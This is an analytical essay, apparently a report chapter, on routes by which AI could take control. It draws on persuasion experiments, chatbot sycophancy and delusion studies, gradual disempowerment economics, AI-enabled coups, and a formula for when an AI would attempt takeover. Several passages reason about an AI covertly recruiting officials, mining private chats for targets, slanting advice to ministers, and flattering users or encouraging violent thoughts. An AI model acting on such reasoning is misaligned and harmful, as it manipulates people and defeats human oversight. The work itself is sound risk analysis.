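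Getting an army officer to disobey orders would be much harder. The officer would risk prison, have colleagues who argued back, and probably have to report a suspicious approach. If the petition results apply at all, an AI would do better to look for officers who already distrusted their government than to try to convert loyal ones. But the experiments tested only arguments and encouragement. Intelligence services also recruit people with money, blackmail and threats, and an AI system that had stolen money or private messages could do the same.

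### Fading effects and unwilling listeners

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their expert comparison. Among the people who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

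An AI could keep talking to people, of course. If 40% of the effect survived each month, and every monthly conversation added another 12.9 points, the total would level off at

12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points

just after each conversation. That is less than twice the effect of talking once. Daily contact might do more, or people might get bored and stop reading. Nobody has yet tested how repeated attempts at persuasion add up over months.

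People also have to choose to listen. Researchers paid everyone in these experiments, and few people would volunteer for a long political argument with a chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the United States and Britain, suggests that many would object to the idea. It reports that people judge political campaigns less legitimate when they learn that the campaigns use AI to talk to people.

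The evidence on whether a warning protects people from AI persuasion is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot became less persuasive when it disclosed that it was trying to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by roughly nine to twelve points, and announcing its aim made no detectable difference. However, that estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with the announcement weakening the effect by six points, so the two experiments may not conflict. An AI system trying to take power would be unlikely to announce its aim anyway.

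The conspiracy experiment also shows that AI can talk people out of false beliefs. If one AI system spread a lie, another with different aims could correct it, and journalists, friends and colleagues would still influence what people believe. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even in ordinary politics, the companies that build the best models could give one side an advantage in every contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

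### People who rely on AI

People who ask AI for advice every day have already chosen to listen to it. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

They then had each of these people talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the internal workings of one model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and assigned people to them at random. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. But people with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener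 to have AI companions in future. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

The warm versions also raised belief that AI is conscious by about five points compared with the cold ones. This might affect AI's power, because people who think an AI can suffer may hesitate to switch it off. The moderately warm versions, rather than the warmest, produced the strongest attachment.

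*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the researchers couldn't assign companionship at random, so loneliness may be partly a cause of chatbot use as well as a result of it.

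Relying on AI could also distort people's beliefs and choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's model Claude over about a week in December 2025. Roughly one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Other users asked Claude for the exact wording of messages to send to partners, and some regretted sending them.

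These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried the severe risk. The figures are approximate because the researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude itself to rate the conversations. They also found that users were more likely than average to approve of conversations with at least a moderate risk. Developers train models partly on what users like, so ordinary commercial training could make the problem worse without anyone intending it.

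*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes much worse cases, based on 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or excessive agreement, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The researchers sought out people who had suffered harm, so the figures can't show how common such conversations are, or whether the users would have become delusional anyway.

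Developers can reduce this behaviour. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had models write new replies for 589 passages from conversations of this kind. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, promoted or supported delusions in 50% of its new ones, and the more recent GPT-5.4 did so in 16%. But newer models weren't always better, and GPT-5.4 did worse when given more of the earlier conversation.

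None of this research suggests that the chatbots were pursuing a plan. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with ideas the user already had, which pushes people in different directions. One user may become convinced that he is a prophet and another that her family is spying on her, but neither belief would make them more useful to an AI trying to run a government. The research shows that some people will let a chatbot influence their most important beliefs, but not that an AI could steer large numbers of people towards a goal of its own choosing. That would also be harder because some users would compare what the AI had told them.

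### Millions of conversations and a few officials

A takeover might require changing the minds of only a few well-placed people, such as the staff who guard a data centre or the advisers a president trusts. AI can also hold millions of conversations at once, each tailored to the listener, which no human conspirator could do.

The ability to talk to millions of people is much less useful for secret recruitment. Suppose that each official whom an AI approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 1% chance of reporting the approach. After 100 approaches, the AI could expect one recruit, and the chance that nobody had reported it would be

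0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

An AI that approached 1,000 people could expect to recruit ten, but its chance of remaining undetected would be less than one in 20,000. Human spies face the same problem, so they choose their targets carefully.

AI might be very good at choosing whom to approach. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and many users tell chatbots about their debts, affairs and resentments. A system with access to those conversations could look for a guard who needed money or an officer who despised his commander, without asking anyone questions that might arouse suspicion. In the 2025 persuasion study, information about the listener made little difference to how persuasive the models were, but they had only a few demographic details and a short explanation of the person's opinion. Years of private conversations would reveal much more, including which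 people it would be risky to approach.

An AI system may not need to recruit an official who relies on it for advice. If a minister asks for a summary of a proposed safety law, the system can leave out the strongest argument for it, and the minister may oppose the law without feeling pressured. Members of the British House of Commons already appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to Sharma and colleagues. People would eventually notice if the system slanted every answer, but they might not notice if it slanted only a few important ones. Colleagues who used a different source could still catch the minister's mistake, but if the whole department consulted the same model, everyone might make it.

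Mental influence could most plausibly contribute to a takeover through AI advisers that officials trust. The experiments measure what happens when a stranger argues with someone for ten minutes, but nobody has measured how far a trusted AI adviser could shift an experienced official's decisions over several years. Researchers could start by giving officials AI advisers with known biases in realistic exercises and recording how often anyone notices the biases.

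### Altering the brain directly

An AI might also change people's feelings without persuading them of anything. Bostrom discusses this as an example of what he calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI does what people asked for in a way they would hate. In IEET's account of the argument, an AI given the goal "make us smile" could achieve it most efficiently by paralysing everybody's face into a smile. If the programmers ruled out direct interference with facial muscles, the AI could turn to the next most efficient method and stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they asked it to make people happy instead, it might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on permanently.

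In the other scenarios, an AI changes minds to get something else, such as a vote or a password. In this one, changing minds is the AI's goal, and the change itself is the disaster. Everyone might live a long time, fed and protected by machines, but they would have lost their friendships, their projects and any ability to choose a different life.

A system clever enough to do this would probably understand that nobody had meant it. This is a common objection to Bostrom's example, but understanding people's intentions only helps if the system's goal is to follow them. A stronger objection is that today's language models don't work from one short, literal goal. Developers train them on a vast number of human judgements, and the models usually interpret everyday requests sensibly. That makes the example less typical of current AI than it seemed in 2014. A subtler version is still possible, in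 which a system learns to produce signs of satisfaction, such as approval ratings, by means that people would reject if they understood them.

Scientists have produced something like the effect that Bostrom describes. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* recounts how, in the 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let patients with implanted electrodes press buttons to stimulate their own brains. The patients reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner had found that rats would press a lever for such stimulation 1,920 times an hour and ignore their other needs. But neuroscientists have since suggested that the rats may have felt craving without enjoyment (The Next Web, 2021). An AI that took constant lever-pressing as proof of happiness could therefore fill the world with people who craved something that gave them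 no pleasure.

Implanting electrodes in everyone would be an enormous physical task, because each person would need brain surgery. If a million surgical teams each operated on two people a day, they would need about 11 years to reach the world's 8.2 billion people, and they would have to overpower anyone who refused. Robots could do the surgery, but an AI with enough of them to operate on the whole population by force would already have taken over.

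Drugs would be easier to distribute but much less precise. The CIA's MKUltra programme spent much of the 1950s and 1960s looking for drugs that could control people's behaviour, and never found a reliable one. Even putting a crowd to sleep is dangerous. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 100 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Advanced AI might design better drugs, but making a person calm or confused is much simpler than making them hold a particular belief. Brains may also be partly unpredictable, even to a very clever designer.

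People might also accept such changes voluntarily. If a company sold a safe implant that made its users blissfully content, some people would buy it and might then lose interest in politics. People with altered brains might no longer object to anything, so it would be hard to say that an AI had gained control against their will. A better test is what they would have wanted before the alteration and whether they understood what they were agreeing to. By that test, people who freely chose the implant wouldn't have suffered a takeover, though an AI could exploit their indifference to carry one out.

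### What mental influence could do alone

An AI could cause serious damage by influencing people's minds, even if it had no other form of power. Chatbots have already encouraged violent thoughts in a few vulnerable users. A system that did this deliberately, or that convinced each of two governments that the other was about to attack, might lead people to kill many others.

By persuading people, an AI could conceivably gain control of governments and armed forces too, since both depend on people obeying instructions. If key officials consistently followed an AI's advice, it would be in charge without owning any weapons. That control would last only as long as the officials trusted the AI, as with any adviser. An AI could also use its influence to start a coup, but soldiers or machines would have to carry it out.

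Persuasion alone probably couldn't make control irreversible. Its effects fade, officials retire and children grow up to disagree with their parents. An AI would have to keep influencing each generation and prevent any group from escaping. This might be possible if everyone grew up with AI teachers, advisers and friends, and AI produced most of their culture. Otherwise the AI would need another source of power over people, such as robots that could do their work or weapons that could defeat them. Implants could make control permanent by removing the wish to resist, but the AI would already have to be powerful enough to install them.

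An AI trying to cause human extinction would use influence over people's minds mainly to recruit helpers and hide what they were doing. Influence might cause extinction directly in only one case, if people found AI companions so satisfying that they stopped having children. Nearly everyone, in every culture, would have to make that choice for generations, because any community that refused could repopulate the Earth.

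## Economic control and economic disruption

An AI system that can't persuade people may still be able to influence them by paying them or cutting off something they need. But a system that crashed the stock market or stopped banks from making payments could do enormous harm without gaining any control over what people did next. To control an economy, AI systems would have to own its most important assets or decide how people use them, and keep doing so when people objected.

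### The crash of May 2010

Financial markets offer some of the best evidence about sudden disruption because software already trades in them much faster than people can. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, American share prices began to collapse. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within minutes. Roughly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared. Prices then recovered much of the loss, and the episode, now known as the flash crash, was over in about 36 minutes.

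WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the explanation of the crash that two American regulators gave after months of work. A trader wanted to protect an investment in shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The trader used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and it sold all the contracts within 20 minutes.

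That rule is flawed because heavy trading doesn't always mean there are many buyers. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If high-speed trading firms then passed those contracts back and forth among themselves, volume might rise to 200,000, and the algorithm would try to sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers.

An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee of eight academics and regulators then made 14 recommendations, including extending temporary changes to how and where trades take place. People could therefore halt the market, undo trades and change the rules. Nobody gained any of those powers by trading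 that afternoon. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, which prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. He had made millions of dollars over several years, and an American court ordered him to give up the money.

One brief accident can't show how bad a deliberate attack would be. An AI system could attack several markets and payment networks at once, and attack them again whenever they recovered. It could also spread rumours that banks were failing. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. An AI that wrote convincing messages to millions of customers might start runs on many banks in one morning.

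Governments have dealt with severe financial disruption before. In March 1933 the US government closed every bank in the country for about a week, and when the banks it judged sound reopened, people put their money back. An AI that stole a fortune by wrecking the payment system might be unable to spend it, because money in an account is a record that other people agree to honour. Until machines could do all the work that keeps AI running, the AI would also need someone to keep paying the staff of power stations and chip factories.

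Financial disruption could therefore cause serious damage and might distract a government at a critical moment, but an AI would need some other source of power to exploit the distraction.

### What financial authorities worry about

In its April 2025 report *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England considered how AI could destabilise markets. If many firms used similar models, the models might all sell at the same time. Models might also collude without their managers intending or knowing it. The Bank also suggested that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and then act to make them more likely. This would be a small example of a misaligned system harming the economy, though the profits would go to the firm that owned it.

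The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the world's largest economies, was concerned in October 2025 about dependence on a few suppliers of AI and computing. If hundreds of banks rely on the same supplier, its failure could affect all of them. The Board also reported that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked good data. The same month, the Bank of England warned that the share prices of technology companies focused on AI looked stretched and could fall sharply if investors became less optimistic. Such a fall could hurt many people without any action by an AI system.

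All these warnings concern disruption. Reliance on a few suppliers could also matter for control, because a bank that can't operate without a certain model can't easily switch that model off.

### How companies could hand over their decisions

Economic decisions could pass to AI without anyone planning it. Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to suggest orders, and a manager approves each one. The manager agrees with nearly all the suggestions, so the company lets the system place small orders by itself. A rival lets its system place every order and change prices every hour, so it needs fewer managers and charges customers less. The first chain has to do the same or lose business. Soon people make only the big decisions, such as where to build a warehouse, and waiting for them delays everything else.

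In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to extend from routine work to investment and supply chain management. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would be at a disadvantage against those that didn't, so a company might give up oversight even if it preferred a world where people made the important decisions.

People can't think much faster when their machines do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine the past century's technological change happening while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had a tenth of the time to understand each development and decide how to respond. Institutions can be even slower than the people in them. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its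 trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

The vaccine case also shows that a human check can survive even when removing it would be very valuable. Pfizer couldn't gain an advantage by skipping the meeting, because the law bound every company that wanted to sell a vaccine in the United States. Competition removes human approval most easily where companies are free to do without it. A law that applies to all of them removes that pressure within a country, but countries would still compete with each other, especially over weapons.

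### Growiec and Prettner's model

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build the same idea into a model of economic growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) They divide everything that goes into production into hardware, *X*, which performs physical actions, and software, *S*, which supplies the instructions and decisions. Output is

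*Y* = *F*(*X*, *S*)

and each input is of little use without the other. If AI can do every kind of thinking that production needs, the supply of software is

*S* = *A*(*hN* + *ψχK*)

*A* is the level of technology, *N* is the number of people and *h* is their average skill. *K* is the stock of machines, *χK* is the part of that stock that does computing, and *ψ* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Companies can build computers much faster than the human population grows, so the second term in the brackets eventually becomes much larger than the first.

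The result is different if people must still make some of the decisions. In an extreme case, each unit of output needs one machine and one human decision. With 100 machines and 100 decisions, the economy produces 100 units. Doubling the number of machines doesn't raise output, because there are still only 100 decisions. If computers can make the decisions too, doubling the number of machines doubles output.

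Growiec and Prettner count high-level management, politics and military command among the tasks that hold back growth as long as people do them. They conclude that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, by which they mean that AI makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere. From historical data, they assume growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover. With one, they think growth might reach 20% to 30%, the pace at which computing power has grown, and they test rates from 5% to 40%. The gap widens quickly:

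| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75%, no takeover | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 1.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 240 times |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 2,600 times |

A country that kept people in charge would fall far behind one that didn't. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. They also describe a world in which people depend on factories and computers that only AI can operate. If the AI in that world stopped working, people might fall back to primitive technology, so they would be very reluctant to switch it off, even if they could.

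These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The AI in the model does every economically valuable task better than people, and energy never runs short. The model also doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is. In Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, the probability of takeover once such AI exists ranges from 1% to 100%, and their comparisons of human welfare start from the moment of takeover.

The assumption that human decisions must hold back growth also seems too strong. A parliament can approve a budget twice as large in about the same number of hours. Binder's calculation, in which an automated economy doubles roughly every year, doesn't require people to give up the power to choose how much of the output to consume. They would probably have to give up control over the details, though. Suppose a company makes 10,000 significant decisions a year and its board reviews 100 of them. If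 the number of decisions doubles every year, after five years the board reviews 100 out of 320,000, or about one in 3,000. The board could still make the most important decisions, but it would rely on AI systems to identify them.

The model is more useful for explaining why people might let this happen against their own interests. Growiec and Prettner ask what risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for faster growth. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and what they consider realistic caution about risk, the planner would go ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. The threshold is this low because they assume that extra wealth adds less and less to well-being, up to a ceiling, whereas extinction ends it. But no such planner exists, and a company that holds back while its rivals go ahead loses business and barely reduces the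 risk.

### What happens when nobody needs people

People have influence partly because the rules give it to them, as voters, shareholders and customers, and partly because companies and governments can't manage without them. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a process in which many small improvements in AI erode both kinds of influence.

Workers can win higher wages by striking because production stops when they do. Governments need people's earnings, and in 2024 taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. Armies need soldiers, which has sometimes helped people win the vote. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam. If AI systems did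 the work, generated the revenue and operated the weapons, people could still protest, but refusing to cooperate would put much less pressure on the government.

Binder compares a fully automated future with countries that depend on oil revenue. He writes that rulers funded by oil can ignore their people, and often do, so full automation "could make every state a petrostate". He adds that none of this is inevitable, because the same machines could build houses and hospitals, and the biggest constraints would be political.

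Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it remains one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Several Gulf monarchies have used oil money to give their citizens generous benefits while allowing them very little say in government. So wealth that doesn't depend on citizens' work needn't make them poor or powerless, but much depends on how secure their political rights are when it arrives. The comparison may also understate the risk from AI, because oil states still need people to serve as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and those people can refuse orders.

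An oil state has human rulers, however. If a few people used AI to become independent of everyone else, most of humanity would be disempowered, but AI systems wouldn't have taken over. An AI takeover would require the rulers to lose control as well, perhaps because competition with each other forced them to delegate more and more, as companies do. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. People already depend completely on electricity without losing the ability to regulate power companies.

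### Whether property and votes would protect people

People often keep property long after anyone needs their work. A retired teacher with a pension fund receives income from companies where she has never worked, and nobody proposes to confiscate her pension because she no longer works. If people owned the AI systems and the robots, they could live on the profits.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) uses this argument to defend its proposal for "A-corps", companies that AI agents would run and people would own. Governments could tax these companies' assets and redistribute them, and people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The owners would also have a reason to watch their companies, because they wouldn't want an AI to spend their assets on its own whims.

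Redistribution could be cheap. If automation made an economy ten times as large, a 10% tax on its output would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. A government could then keep everyone comfortable without being very generous, but it would still need a reason to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues see this as the weakness of the argument, because redistribution replaces people's dependence on employers with dependence on the state at a time when the state needs them less than ever. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud said that people who couldn't contribute economically might have only activism left, and could demand a larger share of what AI produced. With millions of unemployed people campaigning full time, democratic governments might be at a disadvantage against governments that restricted civil liberties.

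*Position* (2026) concludes that governments should pass "token taxes" on the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense, but a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money. The tax would also make governments dependent on revenue from AI, which is the danger illustrated by oil states. Giving people shares in AI companies would avoid some of this problem, because the income wouldn't depend on each year's budget.

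Alaska offers some evidence of how secure such payments are. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half because of a budget deficit. Two years later, a candidate who promised to restore the full payment won the governorship. The promise of money was easy to break, but voters could still punish the people who broke it because officials accepted the election result. Gaining control of those officials, or of the forces that protect them, is a different route to takeover from buying up the economy.

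People could also lose control of property without anyone confiscating it. Imagine that AI systems hold assets worth 1% of what people own. People spend most of their income, so their property grows by 5% a year, while the AI systems reinvest everything and grow by 30%. The AI systems' share catches up after

ln 100 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 22 years

and then pulls ahead very quickly. This calculation assumes that AI systems can hold property that no person has a claim to. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how that might come about. In its scenario, robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons who promise to give their earnings to charity. They become the world's main producers and consumers, and stock markets come to reflect industries in which robots serve other robots. People eventually become a minority of voters as well.

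The scenario needs governments to grant robots legal personhood and the vote, which people could refuse. Even without legal ownership, AI systems could direct property that people own on paper. Shareholders already leave nearly all decisions to managers, and a shareholder who couldn't understand an AI-run company might approve whatever the AI recommended. But shareholders can dismiss a human manager and find another who will follow instructions. They would have the same protection against an AI manager only if they could replace it without ruining the company.

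In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster with hardly any strikes, protest movements or organised opposition, although people have often resisted and redirected new technology. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to provoke serious conflict, perhaps before the technology has its full effect.

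This is a strong reason to doubt that any path to disempowerment would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to win, because the outcome would depend on when they resisted. Strikes lose force as machines take over more of the work, so opposition would be most effective early on, when the danger would be hardest to see and AI might be making most people richer.

### The economy in late 2026

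Companies have adopted AI quickly, though it isn't clear how much authority they have given it. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (August 2026). McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Delegating decisions to AI forces a company's rivals to follow only if it saves the company money or wins it customers, so the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe may still be weak in most industries.

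Software development may offer an example of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Human review could have limited the gains, or users could have had little demand for more software.

AI hasn't yet removed most people's bargaining power as workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap is large for those young people and could be an early sign of wider losses, since companies often find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff. But a fall in hiring for some entry-level jobs doesn't come close to making workers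 unnecessary across the economy.

Employment figures are also a poor guide to who makes the decisions. A company could keep all its staff and let an AI direct them, or replace half of them with AI while its directors kept full control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much of the economy AI controls.

The nearest thing to such a measurement is Anthropic's estimate, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work. An AI company is also likely to delegate to AI much sooner than a hospital or a mining firm, and leading a research task doesn't give Claude control of the company's budget. AI agents have had less impressive results when running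 a business themselves. Binder, writing in August 2026, compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

Computer programs already carry out most trades in American shares, but they trade their owners' money, and the owners can switch them off. No major legal system lets an AI system own property. No large economy is growing at the 20% to 30% a year that Growiec and Prettner expect after a takeover, although people could lose control well before growth reached that level.

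AI systems are therefore very far from controlling an economy. They make more decisions than they did a year ago, but almost entirely with other people's money and under rules that people can change. For early warning, it would be useful to track regularly how much money companies let AI systems spend without a person's approval, how often people overrule the systems, and whether the companies could still operate if they switched them off.

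## Whether takeover needs large changes at all

Takeover means only that AI systems gain control that people can't take back. Automated factories, engineered diseases and AI-run markets might all contribute to that. AI systems might need great power beforehand, to defeat the people in charge, or afterwards, to stop anyone from reversing what they had done. Or they might acquire it only later, by using their control to build whatever they wanted. In that case, robots might cover the planet years after the takeover began in a few government buildings.

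### Seizing a state that already exists

In April 1974, a group of Portuguese army officers took about a day to overthrow a dictatorship that had lasted more than four decades. They used the army's own vehicles and took over radio stations, and the coup left the country's farms and factories unchanged.

Once enough soldiers and officials follow the orders of coup plotters, the plotters control everything the state already owns. The coup fails if too few people obey. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup, but their forces never carried out the planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

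Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for human supporters in a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train military systems to obey them, and the systems might pass every security test before helping with a coup. A few people could also keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. The plotters might not need most of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

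East Germany shows why surveillance alone isn't enough to hold power. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or about one for every 180 people. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi knew a great deal about the government's opponents, but it depended on people who were willing to use force against them.

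AI could strengthen both surveillance and force. If Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies watched everyone in the world, each copy would watch 27 people. If armed machines carried out the orders, no crowd could persuade them to hold their fire. An AI that controlled the chain of command, the surveillance and the machines could run a country without building anything.

This route does require one large change, because somebody has to automate the armed forces first. People might do that themselves, to keep up with rival countries. Until then, an AI that broke into a command system could send false orders, but it would need soldiers to carry them out.

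An AI that controlled one country would not control humanity's future, because other countries would still have armies, and some have nuclear weapons. The takeover would have to spread, which could happen if several governments had bought their military AI from the same company, or if the captured country then outproduced the others.

In the scenarios that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in *AI-enabled coups*, AI systems put a person or a small group in power, so most of humanity would be disempowered but AI wouldn't have taken over. One reader argued that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control them at the same time. The reader also pointed out that if the systems did hand over power, that would be some evidence that their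 developers had succeeded in making them obedient.

### Ruling people who still do the work

After a coup, AI systems would need people to run mines and power stations until machines could do it. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee accepts that AI could in theory direct all these workers through cameras and earpieces, but he doubts that the workers would put up with it and hopes they wouldn't.

His doubt is most convincing if AI tells everybody exactly what to do all day. But rulers seldom need to supervise people that closely. Around 1900, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, administered more than 200 million people. They relied on a much larger number of paid Indian clerks, police officers and soldiers. An AI government could similarly leave most people in ordinary jobs with human managers, and closely supervise only the work it needed most. If human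 politicians announced its decisions, people might not know that an AI was in charge.

The Indian example also shows why this kind of control may not last. British rule depended on cooperation that became harder to secure, and it ended in 1947. Suppose that people ruled by AI had a 0.5% chance each year of overthrowing it. The chance that AI would remain in control for a given time would be:

| Years | Chance that AI is still in control |
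|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

If an AI relied on human workers forever and had a 0.5% chance of losing control each year, it would almost certainly lose control eventually. But if it could replace the workers with machines within 20 years, it would have about a 90% chance of staying in control until then. Its dependence on people would be temporary, and it could build an automated industry after the takeover to make its control permanent. The real yearly risk could be much higher than 0.5%, especially at the beginning, when people would remember living under their own governments and might still know how to run things without AI.

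### When an attempt would be worth the risk

An AI could have a route to power and still have good reasons not to take it. In 2024 Carlsmith published a framework for when a planning AI would choose to attempt a takeover. The AI would have to consider takeover as an option, be able to stick to its plan, and care about some result in the world over a long enough period for the plan to succeed. For example, an AI that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes would have no reason to follow a plan that takes a year.

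The AI would then have to prefer its best takeover plan to its best alternative. Carlsmith lists five considerations: how satisfied it would be without taking over, how much it would value the results of success, how much it would dislike what it had to do to take over, how likely it was to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

A simple formula can combine these. Let *S* be the value of success to the AI, after subtracting its dislike of any lying or killing involved. Let *F* be the value of a failed attempt, *C* the value of the best alternative, and *p* the chance of success. If failure is worse than the alternative and success is better, an attempt is worthwhile when

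*p* > (*C* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*)

Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and cooperating with people is worth 80. Attempting takeover is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 80%. If the AI's dislike of lying and killing lowers the value of success to 70, cooperating is better even when success is certain.

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI risk, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, avoids these calculations by assuming that takeover would be very easy and that there would be many ways to do it. If success is nearly certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter. Having many options also means the AI can probably find one that doesn't involve anything it dislikes. For example, an AI that refuses to kill might still be willing to design another system that kills.

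A weaker AI would have more reason not to attempt takeover. Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made a single paperclip. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure. Takeover could raise that by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the attempt would not be worth even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. And if the AI could gain power only by deceiving officials, a strong aversion to deception might be enough to prevent the attempt, provided developers could reliably instil one.

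How attractive a takeover would be to an AI also depends on the condition of the world afterward. Someone might like to rule a peaceful, prosperous kingdom, but not one they first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. For many goals, a takeover that left the factories and power stations intact would likewise be more attractive than a destructive one. If several AI systems with different goals had to cooperate to take over, each would also have to share the gains.

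Takeover doesn't require great power, but the classic argument assumes great power to explain why so many different AI systems would attempt it. Without that assumption, the argument needs more detail about what the systems want. An AI might still attempt takeover at long odds if it had very little to lose, for example because it valued almost nothing people could offer it or expected its developers to replace it next month. In the example above, if cooperation were worth 1 and failure 0, a 2% chance of success would justify the attempt. Carlsmith thinks the incentives of these earlier, weaker systems deserve attention partly because people might use their work to prepare for stronger ones.

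### Trade and conquest

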